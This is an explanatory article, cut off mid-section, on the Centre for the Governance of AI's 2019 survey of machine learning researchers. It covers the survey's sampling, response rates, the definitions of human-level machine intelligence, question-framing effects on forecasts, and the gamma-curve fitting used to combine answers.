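# The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2019 survey of machine learning researchers

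## What was the 2019 survey, and what did it set out to learn?

In September and October 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then a research group at the University of Oxford, and partners at American universities sent a questionnaire to people who publish research on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data. They took the names from the author lists of two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 524 researchers answered at least part of it. The questions covered when machines would match human workers, which companies and governments deserve trust with AI, whether researchers should work on weapons, and where respondents might move next. Some questions came from a 2016 survey, which some of the same people had also answered.

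*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey's best-known result. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, meaning roughly that machines could do almost all paid work better than the people paid to do it. That was close to the 2016 estimate. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the political findings. It found that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority and 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. On average, respondents trusted international and scientific bodies much more than their own countries' militaries.

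NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, "NIPS" in older papers) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) are two of the most prestigious meetings in the field. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, after peer review, so a year's author list is a convenient way to find people doing leading research. It is less likely to include people who build products and seldom publish.

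### The 2016 survey and its vocabulary

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of advanced AI, ran the earlier survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Dafoe and Zhang later worked on the 2019 survey. The 2016 team wrote to researchers who had published at the 2015 conferences, and 352 responded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that these respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. The press covered the paper widely, and GovAI noted that Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, ranked it the 16th most discussed article of 2017.

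In a less noticed part of the same survey, the team asked some respondents when every human occupation could be automated, and the 50% date was 122 years away. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so this date should have been no later than the date for such machines, but it was more than seventy years later. One survey cannot show how much of such an answer is belief and how much is a reaction to the wording. Asking the same people the same question again gives at least some idea of how firmly they hold their answer, and that was part of the plan for 2019.

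HLMI is the central idea in both surveys, but the abbreviation has slightly different meanings. In 2016 it meant *high-level* machine intelligence, with machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For most respondents in 2019 it meant *human-level* machine intelligence, which was somewhat less demanding because it required only "almost all" economically relevant tasks. Anyone comparing the two years has to state which definition they are using.

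Respondents gave probability forecasts for HLMI, estimating either how likely it was by various dates or by what date it would reach a given likelihood. One version of the 2016 question produced median answers of 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. Three such points are enough to sketch a curve of probability over time, and analysts can then combine many people's curves into one. The headline year is where the combined curve crosses 50%, so a forecast of "50% by 2060" means that HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2060 as not.

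The 2019 team surveyed two groups. Newly contacted authors from the 2018 conferences made up the *cross-sectional sample*, which measured opinion at one point in time. People who had taken part in 2016 made up the *panel sample*. They were given the 2016 definition of HLMI again so that the team could compare each person's two answers, which it did for 49 people. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier survey on AI progress that had questioned the same people twice.

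### Who ran it, and who paid

Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded GovAI in 2018. By its account, GovAI succeeded two smaller groups, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017. It was based at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that applied mathematics, philosophy and social science to large questions about humanity's prospects. In 2019 GovAI was still small, with a core team of seven researchers and sixteen affiliates and collaborators. It was not neutral about the survey's subject. Its *About us* described its focus as the political challenges of "transformative AI", systems whose long-term effects might rival the industrial revolution. Dafoe opened the 2019 annual report by calling the governance of AI "the most important global issue of the coming decades".

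Six people co-wrote all three papers from the survey: Zhang, a political scientist then at Cornell; Dafoe, Markus Anderljung and Noemi Dreksler of GovAI; and Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who were at Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, during the survey. Zhang and Dafoe had also surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 through the polling company YouGov. Some questions in the two surveys were similar, so the team could later compare researchers' answers with the public's.

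GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that Dafoe had a senior job at the AI company DeepMind, which the university would not let him combine with his Oxford post. The survey's fieldwork had ended long before the move. DeepMind was one of the companies whose trustworthiness respondents had rated. Dafoe's affiliation was still Oxford when those ratings were published in 2021, but it is DeepMind on the 2022 forecasting paper.

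The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund helped fund all three papers; GovAI and Zhang had worked together on a $250,000 grant from it in 2018. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that counts potential risks from advanced AI among its focus areas, had recommended a gift of £323,646 to Oxford for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI. A third funder was the Minerva Research Initiative, through which the US Defense Department pays for social science relevant to national security. Its support probably came through the $1.04 million award that the University of Pennsylvania announced for a team under Horowitz studying autonomous systems, ethics and trust. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR, an OECD fellowship on the future of work and the Long-Term Future Fund also supported the forecasting paper.

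A sceptic could suspect bias from this list, because the questionnaire covered both AI safety and military work. The team publicly registered its analysis plans on the Open Science Framework, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Registration does not prevent bias in the choice of questions, where a funder's or an author's outlook is more likely to show.

### Why ask researchers to forecast

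By 2022, Zhang and colleagues had counted 19 surveys, the earliest from 1972, that asked when something like human-level AI would arrive. Policymakers would like warning of large changes. Trends in computing and test scores offer some guidance, but parts of AI progress are hard to measure, so asking the people who do the work is an obvious next step.

Expert forecasts of AI progress may be unreliable. Grace and colleagues raised this objection to their own work, noting that a long-term study of political forecasting had found that experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, and that AI advances through scientific breakthroughs, which look harder to predict than elections. They answered that long-run progress can be regular even when individual breakthroughs are not, as in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy, and that experts could draw on such regularities. They added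 that pooled predictions tend to be much more accurate than those of a randomly chosen individual.

Both points are reasonable, but they don't show that machine learning researchers can predict when HLMI will arrive. Pooling forecasts removes errors that differ from person to person, but not a bias that the whole field shares. Grace and colleagues seem to have had this problem in mind when they also asked for forecasts of 32 narrower achievements, or *milestones*, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. Respondents expected 20 of them within ten years, soon enough to check the forecasts.

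A forecast that the whole field shares is also worth knowing about even if it is mistaken. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, researchers' beliefs about timing could affect what they choose to work on.

### Why their political views matter

The case for asking AI researchers about trust, weapons and publication is that they influence how AI gets built and used. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) traced that influence to two sources. First, AI researchers form what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts with recognised knowledge, shared beliefs about their subject and a common policy project. Nuclear scientists formed a similar community in the arms control debates that led to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Second, AI researchers were scarce, which gave employers reason to listen to them. Companies were paying specialists with little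 or no industry experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had himself told researchers to "vote with their feet".

Google had found this out in 2018. Under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, the company was using AI to help analyse video from military drones, work that could also improve the targeting of strikes. An internal letter of protest had more than 3,100 signatures by 4 April, when *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported on it. The total reached about 4,000, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018), and then a dozen employees resigned and more than 1,000 academics signed a petition. At the start of June a Google executive told staff that the company would not seek to extend the work, and within a week Google published a set of AI principles.

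The victory was limited, because Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out and said it would continue to work with governments and militaries in other ways. Belfield also pointed to protests that had achieved less, such as letters against technology companies' contracts with US immigration agencies.

Open letters are flawed evidence of opinion because only people who agree with them sign. Four thousand signatures at one company don't show what everyone else in the field thinks, and many of the signatories may not have been AI researchers. AI Impacts had the same problem in 2016 with concern about AI risk, where it was hard to tell whether the people voicing concern were a vocal minority or part of a larger group. Belfield thought that researchers' future influence would depend partly on whether they stayed united. A survey was a better way to judge that than letters because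 it could also reach people who had signed nothing.

The other dispute at the time was over publication. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a system that produced unusually coherent text. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive material in bulk. It released a much smaller version instead, followed by larger ones in stages. This departed from the field's habit of open sharing, and OpenAI called it an experiment, without claiming to be sure it was right. (Dafoe was among those it thanked for comments on a draft.) When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The survey's main fieldwork ran from 16 September to 13 October, so most respondents gave their views on publication before the full model was released.

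### One questionnaire, three papers

The team published the results in parts, divided by subject. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) came out as a policy report in January 2021, and a conference paper on the immigration results followed in May. The governance paper, which covers trust, safety, publication and military work, was published that August in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, where the 2016 results had also appeared. In June 2022 the team published the forecasts for HLMI and for the milestones, along with views on whether HLMI would be good for humanity.

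The immigration results bear on the bargaining power that Belfield described, since a threat to leave is more credible from people who might really go. Remco Zwetsloot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology joined the team for this part. The main finding of *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) is that the United States was easily the most popular destination. Of respondents living elsewhere, 58% gave themselves a better than one-in-four chance of moving there within three years, against 35% for the United Kingdom and 28% for Canada. One in four is a low threshold, so these figures indicate openness to moving more than firm plans. China appealed mainly to people who had taken their first degree there. When considering a move, 91% of respondents cared about professional opportunities and 47% about the ease of immigration. Yet 69% of those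 living in the United States considered visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good AI research in the country, compared with 44% in Britain and 29% in Canada.

The delay matters most for the forecasting paper, because its answers were more than two and a half years old when it was published. They reflect what researchers thought in 2019, which is important when comparing them with anything that came later.

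## Who was asked, and who answered?

The survey had 524 respondents, but the 2060 forecast for human-level machine intelligence comes from only 289 of them. Those 289 are about 11% of the conference authors the team contacted.

### From invitation to forecast

Zhang and colleagues report in the forecasting paper that they contacted all 2,652 authors who had published at ICML in July 2018 or NeurIPS that December, and that 524 (20%) responded. They dropped 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions and two who had entered unintelligible text instead of a number. They also dropped 12 whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible in a cumulative forecast because HLMI can't be less likely to arrive within twenty years than within ten. That left 296 people, 198 from ICML and 108 from NeurIPS, with ten counted in both groups. Seven of the 296 do not appear in the HLMI results,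 presumably because they gave usable forecasts only for milestones.

The panel shrank even more. The team wrote again to the 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied (24%), but only 49 gave HLMI forecasts that the team could match to their earlier ones. Some of this loss was probably unavoidable, because the 2016 team had asked some respondents about the automation of occupations instead of HLMI. The 352 were only 21% of the 1,634 authors whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2016, so the 49 are 3% of the original list. This is one reason to be careful with the panel's apparent move towards later dates.

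Because of a technical error, part of the sample received questionnaires with some questions missing. The team sent out a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. Some of the "2019" forecasts were therefore made about five months after the rest, in the week the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. The error may also explain some of the 214 missing forecasts, because anyone who ignored the second email might never have seen the questions. The governance paper mentions only the autumn fieldwork, so the error may have affected only the forecasting part of the survey.

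### Two totals that do not fit

In the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues also report 524 responses, but out of 3,030 people contacted, a 17% response rate. They count the people from the 2016 survey among the 524. The forecasting paper contradicts this, attributing all 524 responses to the 2018 authors and listing the panel's 84 replies separately.

The governance paper's version looks more likely. Zwetsloot and colleagues' conference paper on immigration also gives 3,030 and includes the panel. The forecasting paper itself uses all 524 respondents in a comparison that it says covers everyone contacted in 2019. If the 524 include the 84 panel members, only 440 of the newly contacted authors responded, a rate of about 17% rather than 20%. Up to 84 of the 214 people who apparently skipped the forecasts could then be panel members, whose forecasts the team analysed separately, so as few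 as 130 may really have skipped them.

Even then the totals don't match, because 2,652 and 352 make 3,004, which is 26 short of 3,030. The number of people reported for the 2016 survey also varies, with 352 in most places, 406 in that survey's own demographic comparison and 472 in a table on the 2019 panel. Different rules for counting half-finished questionnaires may be the cause. None of this changes the 289 forecasts or the 49 matched pairs, but anyone who quotes a response rate for the 2019 survey should say which total they used.

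Zhang and colleagues wrote that their response rate was higher than those of other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed, but by either count it was slightly lower than the 21% of the 2016 survey, its predecessor. Response rates are hard to compare because studies calculate them differently. The 2019 team counted anyone who had completed at least part of the questionnaire. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Zwetsloot worked, sent a survey to 2,325 people with AI doctorates from American universities and reported a response rate of 11%. It used a stricter standard, dividing the number of completed questionnaires by the number of people who were or might have been eligible.

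### What each person was given

A lottery gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card, so taking part was worth $25 on average. The median respondent took 17.4 minutes. That is good pay for a doctoral student but much less attractive to a specialist on an industry salary.

Nobody answered every question, because the software gave each person a random selection: five of 13 governance issues to rate for importance, five organisations to rate for trustworthiness, three of seven parts of a research project to consider for sharing, and two of three military uses of AI. Newly contacted authors each forecast three of 22 milestones, while panel members received the milestones they had seen in 2016. Each person also saw only one of the two framings of the HLMI question, which specified either years or probabilities.

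Showing each respondent a random selection of items kept the questionnaire short without biasing the results, but it made the estimates less precise. A governance issue shown to five people in every 13 can have had only about 200 ratings, and the average milestone had 36.5 forecasts. Most individual findings therefore rest on answers from fewer than 524 people.

For the governance questions, the team replaced "don't know" and missing answers with the overall average. This doesn't change the average, but it may make respondents look more alike than they were. When more than 10% of the answers to a question were missing, the team added a marker for missing data to its statistical models to check whether the people who had not answered differed from the rest.

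The team says it largely followed its preregistered plan. In the forecasting paper, it reports one departure, a new method of combining individual forecasts. It also ran the planned method, so readers can compare the two.

### How typical were the respondents?

The respondents worked or studied in 27 countries. Of the 452 whose country the team could establish, 209 lived in the United States and 54 in Britain. Only 21 lived in China, although 84 had taken their first degree there. Ratings of Chinese companies and the Chinese government therefore came mostly from people living elsewhere. This imbalance has more to do with who published at the conferences than with who chose to reply, since 12% of both respondents and non-respondents worked in Asia.

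To check whether the people who replied were unusual in other ways, the team randomly sampled 446 people who had not replied and looked up their details on public pages such as LinkedIn.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Current PhD students | 33% | 20% |
| Men | 91% | 89% |
| First degree from Asia | 39% | 43% |
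| Mean year of first degree | 2009 | 2008 |

The h-index roughly measures a researcher's output and influence. Someone with an h-index of 14 has written 14 papers with at least 14 citations each. Some people work in both academia and industry, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

Respondents were more junior than non-respondents and more likely to work in academia. The differences in h-index, citations, academic employment and student status are too large to attribute to chance, but the gender difference is not. When the team considered all the characteristics together, a low h-index and an academic job each still predicted a reply, but being a PhD student no longer did, probably because students tend to have low h-indexes. The lottery prize may have contributed to this pattern, though busy senior people have many other reasons not to answer a questionnaire. The team could not find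 an h-index for 17% of the people it looked up.

Zhang and colleagues saw no evidence of "concerning levels of response bias". That conclusion is fair for the characteristics they measured and for the HLMI forecasts. Neither citation counts nor academic employment predicted when a respondent expected HLMI, and in 2016 neither citations nor seniority did. Adding more senior researchers would probably not have changed the forecast much.

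Two groups can match on age, sex and employer and still disagree about AI. Zwetsloot and colleagues were more open about this in an endnote to their immigration report. They wrote that they did not know why some researchers had replied and others had not, and that they had no data for comparing response rates across attitudes. For example, they said, people who disliked the United States or Britain might have ignored a survey from universities in those countries, which would make both countries look more attractive than they are.

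Of the respondents, 68% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Suppose that researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, with response rates of 22% and 11%. The overall response rate would be about 17%, as the governance paper reports, but only about 52% of the people contacted would hold this view. There is no evidence that the gap in response rates was that large, but comparing the h-indexes, employers and degrees of respondents and non-respondents could not have detected it.

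Survey researchers can reduce this risk by telling people little about the subject beforehand. Grace and colleagues left the content and goals of the 2016 survey out of their invitation, reasoning that people with strong views may be more likely to take part. They said they still could not rule out bias from characteristics they had not measured. Markus Anderljung, one of the 2019 team, later raised a similar concern about AI Impacts' next survey. In an online discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), he asked whether the fairly prominent logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had affected who took part. MIRI is known for its warnings about advanced AI.

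The forecasts have a further problem because the team compared non-respondents with all 524 respondents, not just the 289 whose HLMI forecasts it used. Some people answered other parts of the questionnaire but gave no forecast, and they may have been the ones who thought such forecasts were guesswork. If so, the published curve leaves out many of the researchers who most doubted that HLMI could be forecast. How their absence affects the date is hard to tell, since a person who refuses to guess may expect HLMI early, late or never.

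The panel differed from the people who dropped out in one characteristic linked to forecasts, the region of their first degree. Of the 2016 respondents who did not reply in 2019, 29% had first degrees from Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. In 2016, people with Asian first degrees had forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those with North American degrees had forecast the same chance within 74 years. The panel therefore probably leans towards people who expected HLMI late. This matters less for changes over time, because the team compared each person's answer with their own earlier one, but it makes the panel's dates a poor guide to the views of the whole field.

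### Who was never invited

The 2019 team chose NeurIPS and ICML to match the 2016 survey, whose organisers had picked them because they were the two largest general machine learning conferences and their papers were widely cited. Zhang and colleagues say that this choice may underrepresent industry researchers who focus on products, and that the sample may lean towards theory over applied work and towards machine learning over other approaches to AI. Zwetsloot and colleagues say that engineers and entrepreneurs may also be underrepresented. In a shorter 2022 version of the governance paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that future surveys also include AI ethics experts and social scientists who study the effects of AI, partly because this might bring in more women.

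These omissions may not matter much for the date of HLMI. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had put an almost identical question to a broader group. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2057 among the machine learning researchers, 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists. Grace and colleagues cautioned that the groups might still differ on other subjects. They may well differ on trust in technology companies, since many of the people missing from the author lists build those companies' products.

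## What exactly were researchers asked about human-level AI?

In 2019 the newly contacted authors forecast *human-level* machine intelligence, while the panel forecast *high-level* machine intelligence, as it had in 2016. The definitions of the two terms differ in almost every clause.

| | Human-level (new authors) | High-level (panel) |
|---|---|---|
| How many tasks | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Every task |
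| Which tasks | Those in the O*NET database | No list |
| Machines | All machines, taken collectively | "Unaided" machines |
| Standard to beat | The median human paid to do the task in 2019 | "Human workers", with no date |
| Cost | Not mentioned | Cheaper than human workers |
| What to ignore | Tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service | Aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror |
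| Feasibility | Not mentioned | Think of feasibility, not adoption |
| State of the world | Not mentioned | Assume that science continues without major negative disruption |

The Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, is an American database of the tasks that make up current occupations. The 2019 survey used it to specify which tasks counted, so in principle someone could check them one by one. The 2016 wording referred to no similar list, and it is unclear whether "every task" includes things that nobody does for a living.

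Suppose that by 2045 machines can do 95% of the listed tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, but running the machines costs ten times as much as hiring that person. Human-level machine intelligence would have arrived, because it requires machines to be better at more than 90% of the tasks, regardless of cost. High-level machine intelligence would not have arrived, because people would still be cheaper at those tasks and better at the other 5%, which would rule it out even if machines became cheaper than people.

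The 90% threshold is a share of tasks, not weighted by hours or wages. Since an occupation consists of many tasks, machines could pass the threshold while most occupations still had some work left for people. The standard machines must beat is fixed at 2019 human performance, so it doesn't rise if people later become better at their jobs, perhaps with better tools.

Grace and colleagues based their 2016 definition on an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which had asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They made the definition more demanding, partly because, as AI Impacts explained, they feared that people had taken the original to mean a fairly low level of performance. The 2019 definition was less demanding than theirs but more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's.

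Other things being equal, an easier target should get an earlier date. But the new respondents didn't receive two instructions that would probably have made their forecasts earlier. They weren't told to assume that science would continue without disruption, so they could allow for wars or economic collapse. They also weren't told to think about feasibility. A machine that a laboratory could build but hasn't built arguably counts under the 2016 definition, but a new respondent might reasonably not have counted it until it was built.

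Nobody knows how far these differences cancel out. The team could have found out by giving each definition to a random half of the new authors. Comparing the new authors with the panel can't settle the question, because the two groups also differed in other ways.

Later surveys have used different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for "artificial general intelligence". To meet its definition, a commercially available system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The expensive machines of 2045 would cost too much to qualify. They might also do too few of the tasks in some occupations, because machines that can do 95% of tasks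 across the whole economy could still do well under 90% of those in a particular occupation.

### Years or probabilities

The team also varied the form of the question. New authors given the fixed-years framing estimated the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. Those given the fixed-probabilities framing estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Panel members were given the same probabilities, but their fixed years were 10, 20 and 40.

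The 40-year figure came from a typing error in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which was meant to ask about 50 years, as it did for other questions. (The 2016 paper's methods appendix gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which doesn't match what AI Impacts says respondents saw.) Zhang and colleagues kept 40 for the panel so that the answers would be comparable. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also used it, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed that survey's data.

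Under either framing, an answer is one point on a person's cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability of HLMI by each date, so the framing should not change the forecast. Someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 40 years should write "40 years" when the question supplies 50%, and "50%" when it supplies 40 years. The median answers from 2016 and 2023, both about the 2016 definition, show that respondents as a group were not consistent across the two framings.

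| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15, 40 and 100 years | 1%, 10% and 30% |
| 2023 | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

In 2016, researchers asked to name the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing chose one 40 years away, but those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. By 2023 researchers expected HLMI much sooner, but the gap remained. Those asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while those asked for the probability within 20 years said 30%.

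### The size of the effect in 2019

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of question framing among the 289 new authors with a linear regression, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with earlier or later forecasts when the others stay constant. The outcome variable was the logarithm of the time until each person's 50% date. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.570, with a standard error of 0.195.

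The paper describes the regression's outcome as the logarithm of "the year", but it must be the logarithm of the number of years from the survey. The baseline in the simplest model is 4.208, the logarithm of about 67, whereas the logarithm of a year such as 2060 is about 7.6.

Turning the coefficient into a percentage takes one more step. Let Y be the number of years that a typical respondent would give in the fixed-years framing, and P the number in the fixed-probabilities framing. Then

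log P = log Y − 0.570

P = Y × exp(−0.570) ≈ 0.57 × Y

P is 57% of Y, or about 43% shorter, so a forecast of 50 years in one framing would correspond to about 28 years in the other.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines 57% shorter, apparently reading the coefficient itself as a percentage. This is approximately correct for small coefficients (−0.05 means about 5% shorter) but inaccurate for large ones. A 57% reduction would need a coefficient of about −0.84. The error is easy to miss here because the coefficient and the multiplier are nearly the same number, apart from the sign. The same error seems to affect the paper's claim that people with first degrees from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than people with North American degrees. The coefficient in the model that the paper cites for this is −0.472, which means timelines were 38% shorter.

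Even the corrected 43% is imprecise. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 17% to 61% shorter.

Anyone citing the framing result should include the paper's caveat that neither framing nor any other significant predictor would remain significant after Holm's correction. The regressions tested many predictors, and the more predictors a team tests, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. Holm's correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests.

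This seems too cautious for framing. The fullest model had 16 predictors, so if the correction covered only those, the strongest would need a p-value below 0.05 divided by 16, or about 0.003. The coefficient and standard error for framing give a p-value of about 0.004, just above that threshold. Framing was also an experimental treatment, unlike a respondent's citation count or employer, and the team had good reason to expect the effect because the 2016 survey had found it.

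The 2016 evidence for a framing effect was itself modest. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that no statistical analysis supported a difference between the framings. They seem to have overlooked a regression in Grace and colleagues' appendix, where the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.341 (p = 0.044), meaning timelines about 29% shorter. That result alone wouldn't persuade many people, but Grace and colleagues also saw framing effects in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies, and AI Impacts reported the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

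The 2019 framing effect is very unlikely to be an accident of testing too many predictors, because the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 both found an effect in the same direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, in which 1,714 people forecast HLMI. The 50% date was 34 years away in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away in the other.

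### Why the answers differ

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, a short web page, named the effect but did not explain it, and Zhang and colleagues left the cause to future research. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a later survey led by Noemi Dreksler, who had also worked on the 2019 one. In the fixed-years framing, a person who thinks that an event may never happen can give a low probability for every date. In the fixed-probabilities framing, that person has to name a year by which the event will be 90% likely, even if they think it never will be. The researchers suggest that the lack of a "never" option may have made such forecasts too early.

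In the 2023 data that Adamczewski examined, the median answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years, so a few people must have entered enormous numbers. At least some of them probably meant "never". Others who would have said "never" may have given an ordinary number because the question required one.

Dreksler and colleagues tested the effect again in May 2024, when they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive or feel things from its own point of view. The fixed probabilities were 10%, 50% and 90%, as in the older surveys, but the fixed dates were 2024, 2034 and 2100. This time the framings produced no significant difference in people's median forecasts (p = 0.882).

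In the raw answers, researchers asked to name a year for a 90% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 2100, while those asked for the probability by 2100 said 70%. Asking for a probability instead of a year usually produces later forecasts in this way. At nearer dates, the effect was absent or slightly reversed. The group asked for years put the 10% point at 2030 and the 50% point at 2050, while the other group gave 25% for 2034. The gap therefore appeared at later dates, where a belief that human-level AI will never arrive should matter most. In answer to a separate question, the researchers gave an average chance of 29% that AI would never have subjective experience.

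This fits the "never" explanation well, but the HLMI forecasts fit it less well, because answers also differ between the framings at low probabilities. In 2023, respondents put a 10% chance of HLMI five years away in one framing and ten years away in the other, and doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive can hardly account for that. The gap is larger in the 2016 answers about automating the job of AI researcher. The median respondent put a 50% chance of it 50 years away, yet the median probability for 50 years was only 10%. For "never" to explain that whole gap, a large share of respondents would have to think the job could probably never be automated.

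Asking when HLMI will be 90% likely assumes that it will be one day, which may also make people more confident about nearer dates. This is speculation, and the usual design of these surveys can't test it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent gets the same framing throughout, to reduce confusion. That is sensible for a questionnaire, but it means that nobody shows respondents the inconsistency and asks which answer they would keep.

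### Which framing to believe

Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, and the 2023 survey team still did not know. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment in which people gave either probabilities for fixed values or values for fixed probabilities. Fixed values, the counterpart of fixed years, produced slightly but consistently more accurate and precise answers, with fewer self-contradictory sequences. Most participants also preferred them. If this carried over to HLMI, it would favour the later dates. But the advantage was small, and an experiment on estimating quantities in general is weak evidence about forecasts of an unprecedented event decades away.

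The 2019 team, like the 2016 team, pooled the two framings. The 2060 date therefore falls between the noticeably different dates that the two groups would have given separately. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" for this reason. He would still combine the framings, because readers need a usable result and scientists normally combine things that are only partly alike. That is a fair defence of publishing one curve, provided readers can also see the curve for each framing.

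## How were individual answers combined into one forecast?

The 289 people behind the 2060 forecast answered questions framed in two different ways, so one person's answers might not share a single date or probability with another's. To make the answers comparable, Zhang and colleagues first turned each person's three answers into a full curve, with a probability for every date. They then combined the curves, without showing respondents either step.

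### From three answers to a curve

The team used gamma distributions, a family of curves in which two numbers fix everything: the *shape* (k) and the *scale* (θ, measured here in years). The probability that HLMI has arrived within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ

where Γ(k), the gamma function, is the constant that makes the curve end at 100%.

The gamma distribution is easier to picture when its shape, k, is a whole number. Suppose HLMI needs k breakthroughs, one after another, and each takes θ years on average but could come at any moment. F(t) is the chance that the last breakthrough has happened within t years, and the average total wait is k × θ. With a shape of 1, the curve rises fastest at the start. With a larger shape, the probability stays near zero for a while before it climbs.

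The team did not claim that AI research works like this. Gamma curves are convenient because they start at zero, never fall and can stretch far into the future. Analyses of AI Impacts' surveys also used them. Adamczewski objected that those analyses had never justified the choice, and he knew of no strong argument for any particular family of curves.

A hypothetical respondent might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, a 50% chance within 30 years and a 90% chance within 100 years. To fit a curve to these answers by least squares, a computer tries values for the curve's shape and scale, finds the difference between the curve and the respondent's probability at each of the three dates, squares the differences and adds them up. It keeps adjusting the shape and scale until the total stops falling.

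| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | |
| Shape 1, scale 43 | 21% | 50% | 90% | 0.0116 |
| Shape 2, scale 18 | 11% | 50% | 97% | 0.0056 |
| Shape 1.5, scale 27 | 14% | 47% | 94% | 0.0037 |

The last curve is about the best available, and it misses all three answers. A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly, but usually not three. The misses are only three or four percentage points, but they look larger in years. The curve reaches 10% after 8 years, 50% after 32 and 90% after 84, while the respondent's answer for 90% was 100 years.

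Adamczewski found much worse fits in the 2023 data. Least squares treats a miss of five percentage points the same whether the respondent said 50% or 99%, and it often matched two answers closely at the expense of the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He also tried a scoring rule that penalises false near-certainty more heavily, and curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. Neither changed the group forecast much, so the choice of gamma curves probably had little effect on the 2060 date.

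The use of a gamma curve may matter more for findings about individuals. The 2019 regression on question framing used each person's own 50% date, but people in the fixed-years framing were never asked for one. If someone's probability was still below 50% at the last date in the question, 50 years away, their 50% date came from extending the gamma curve past that point.

### From many curves to one

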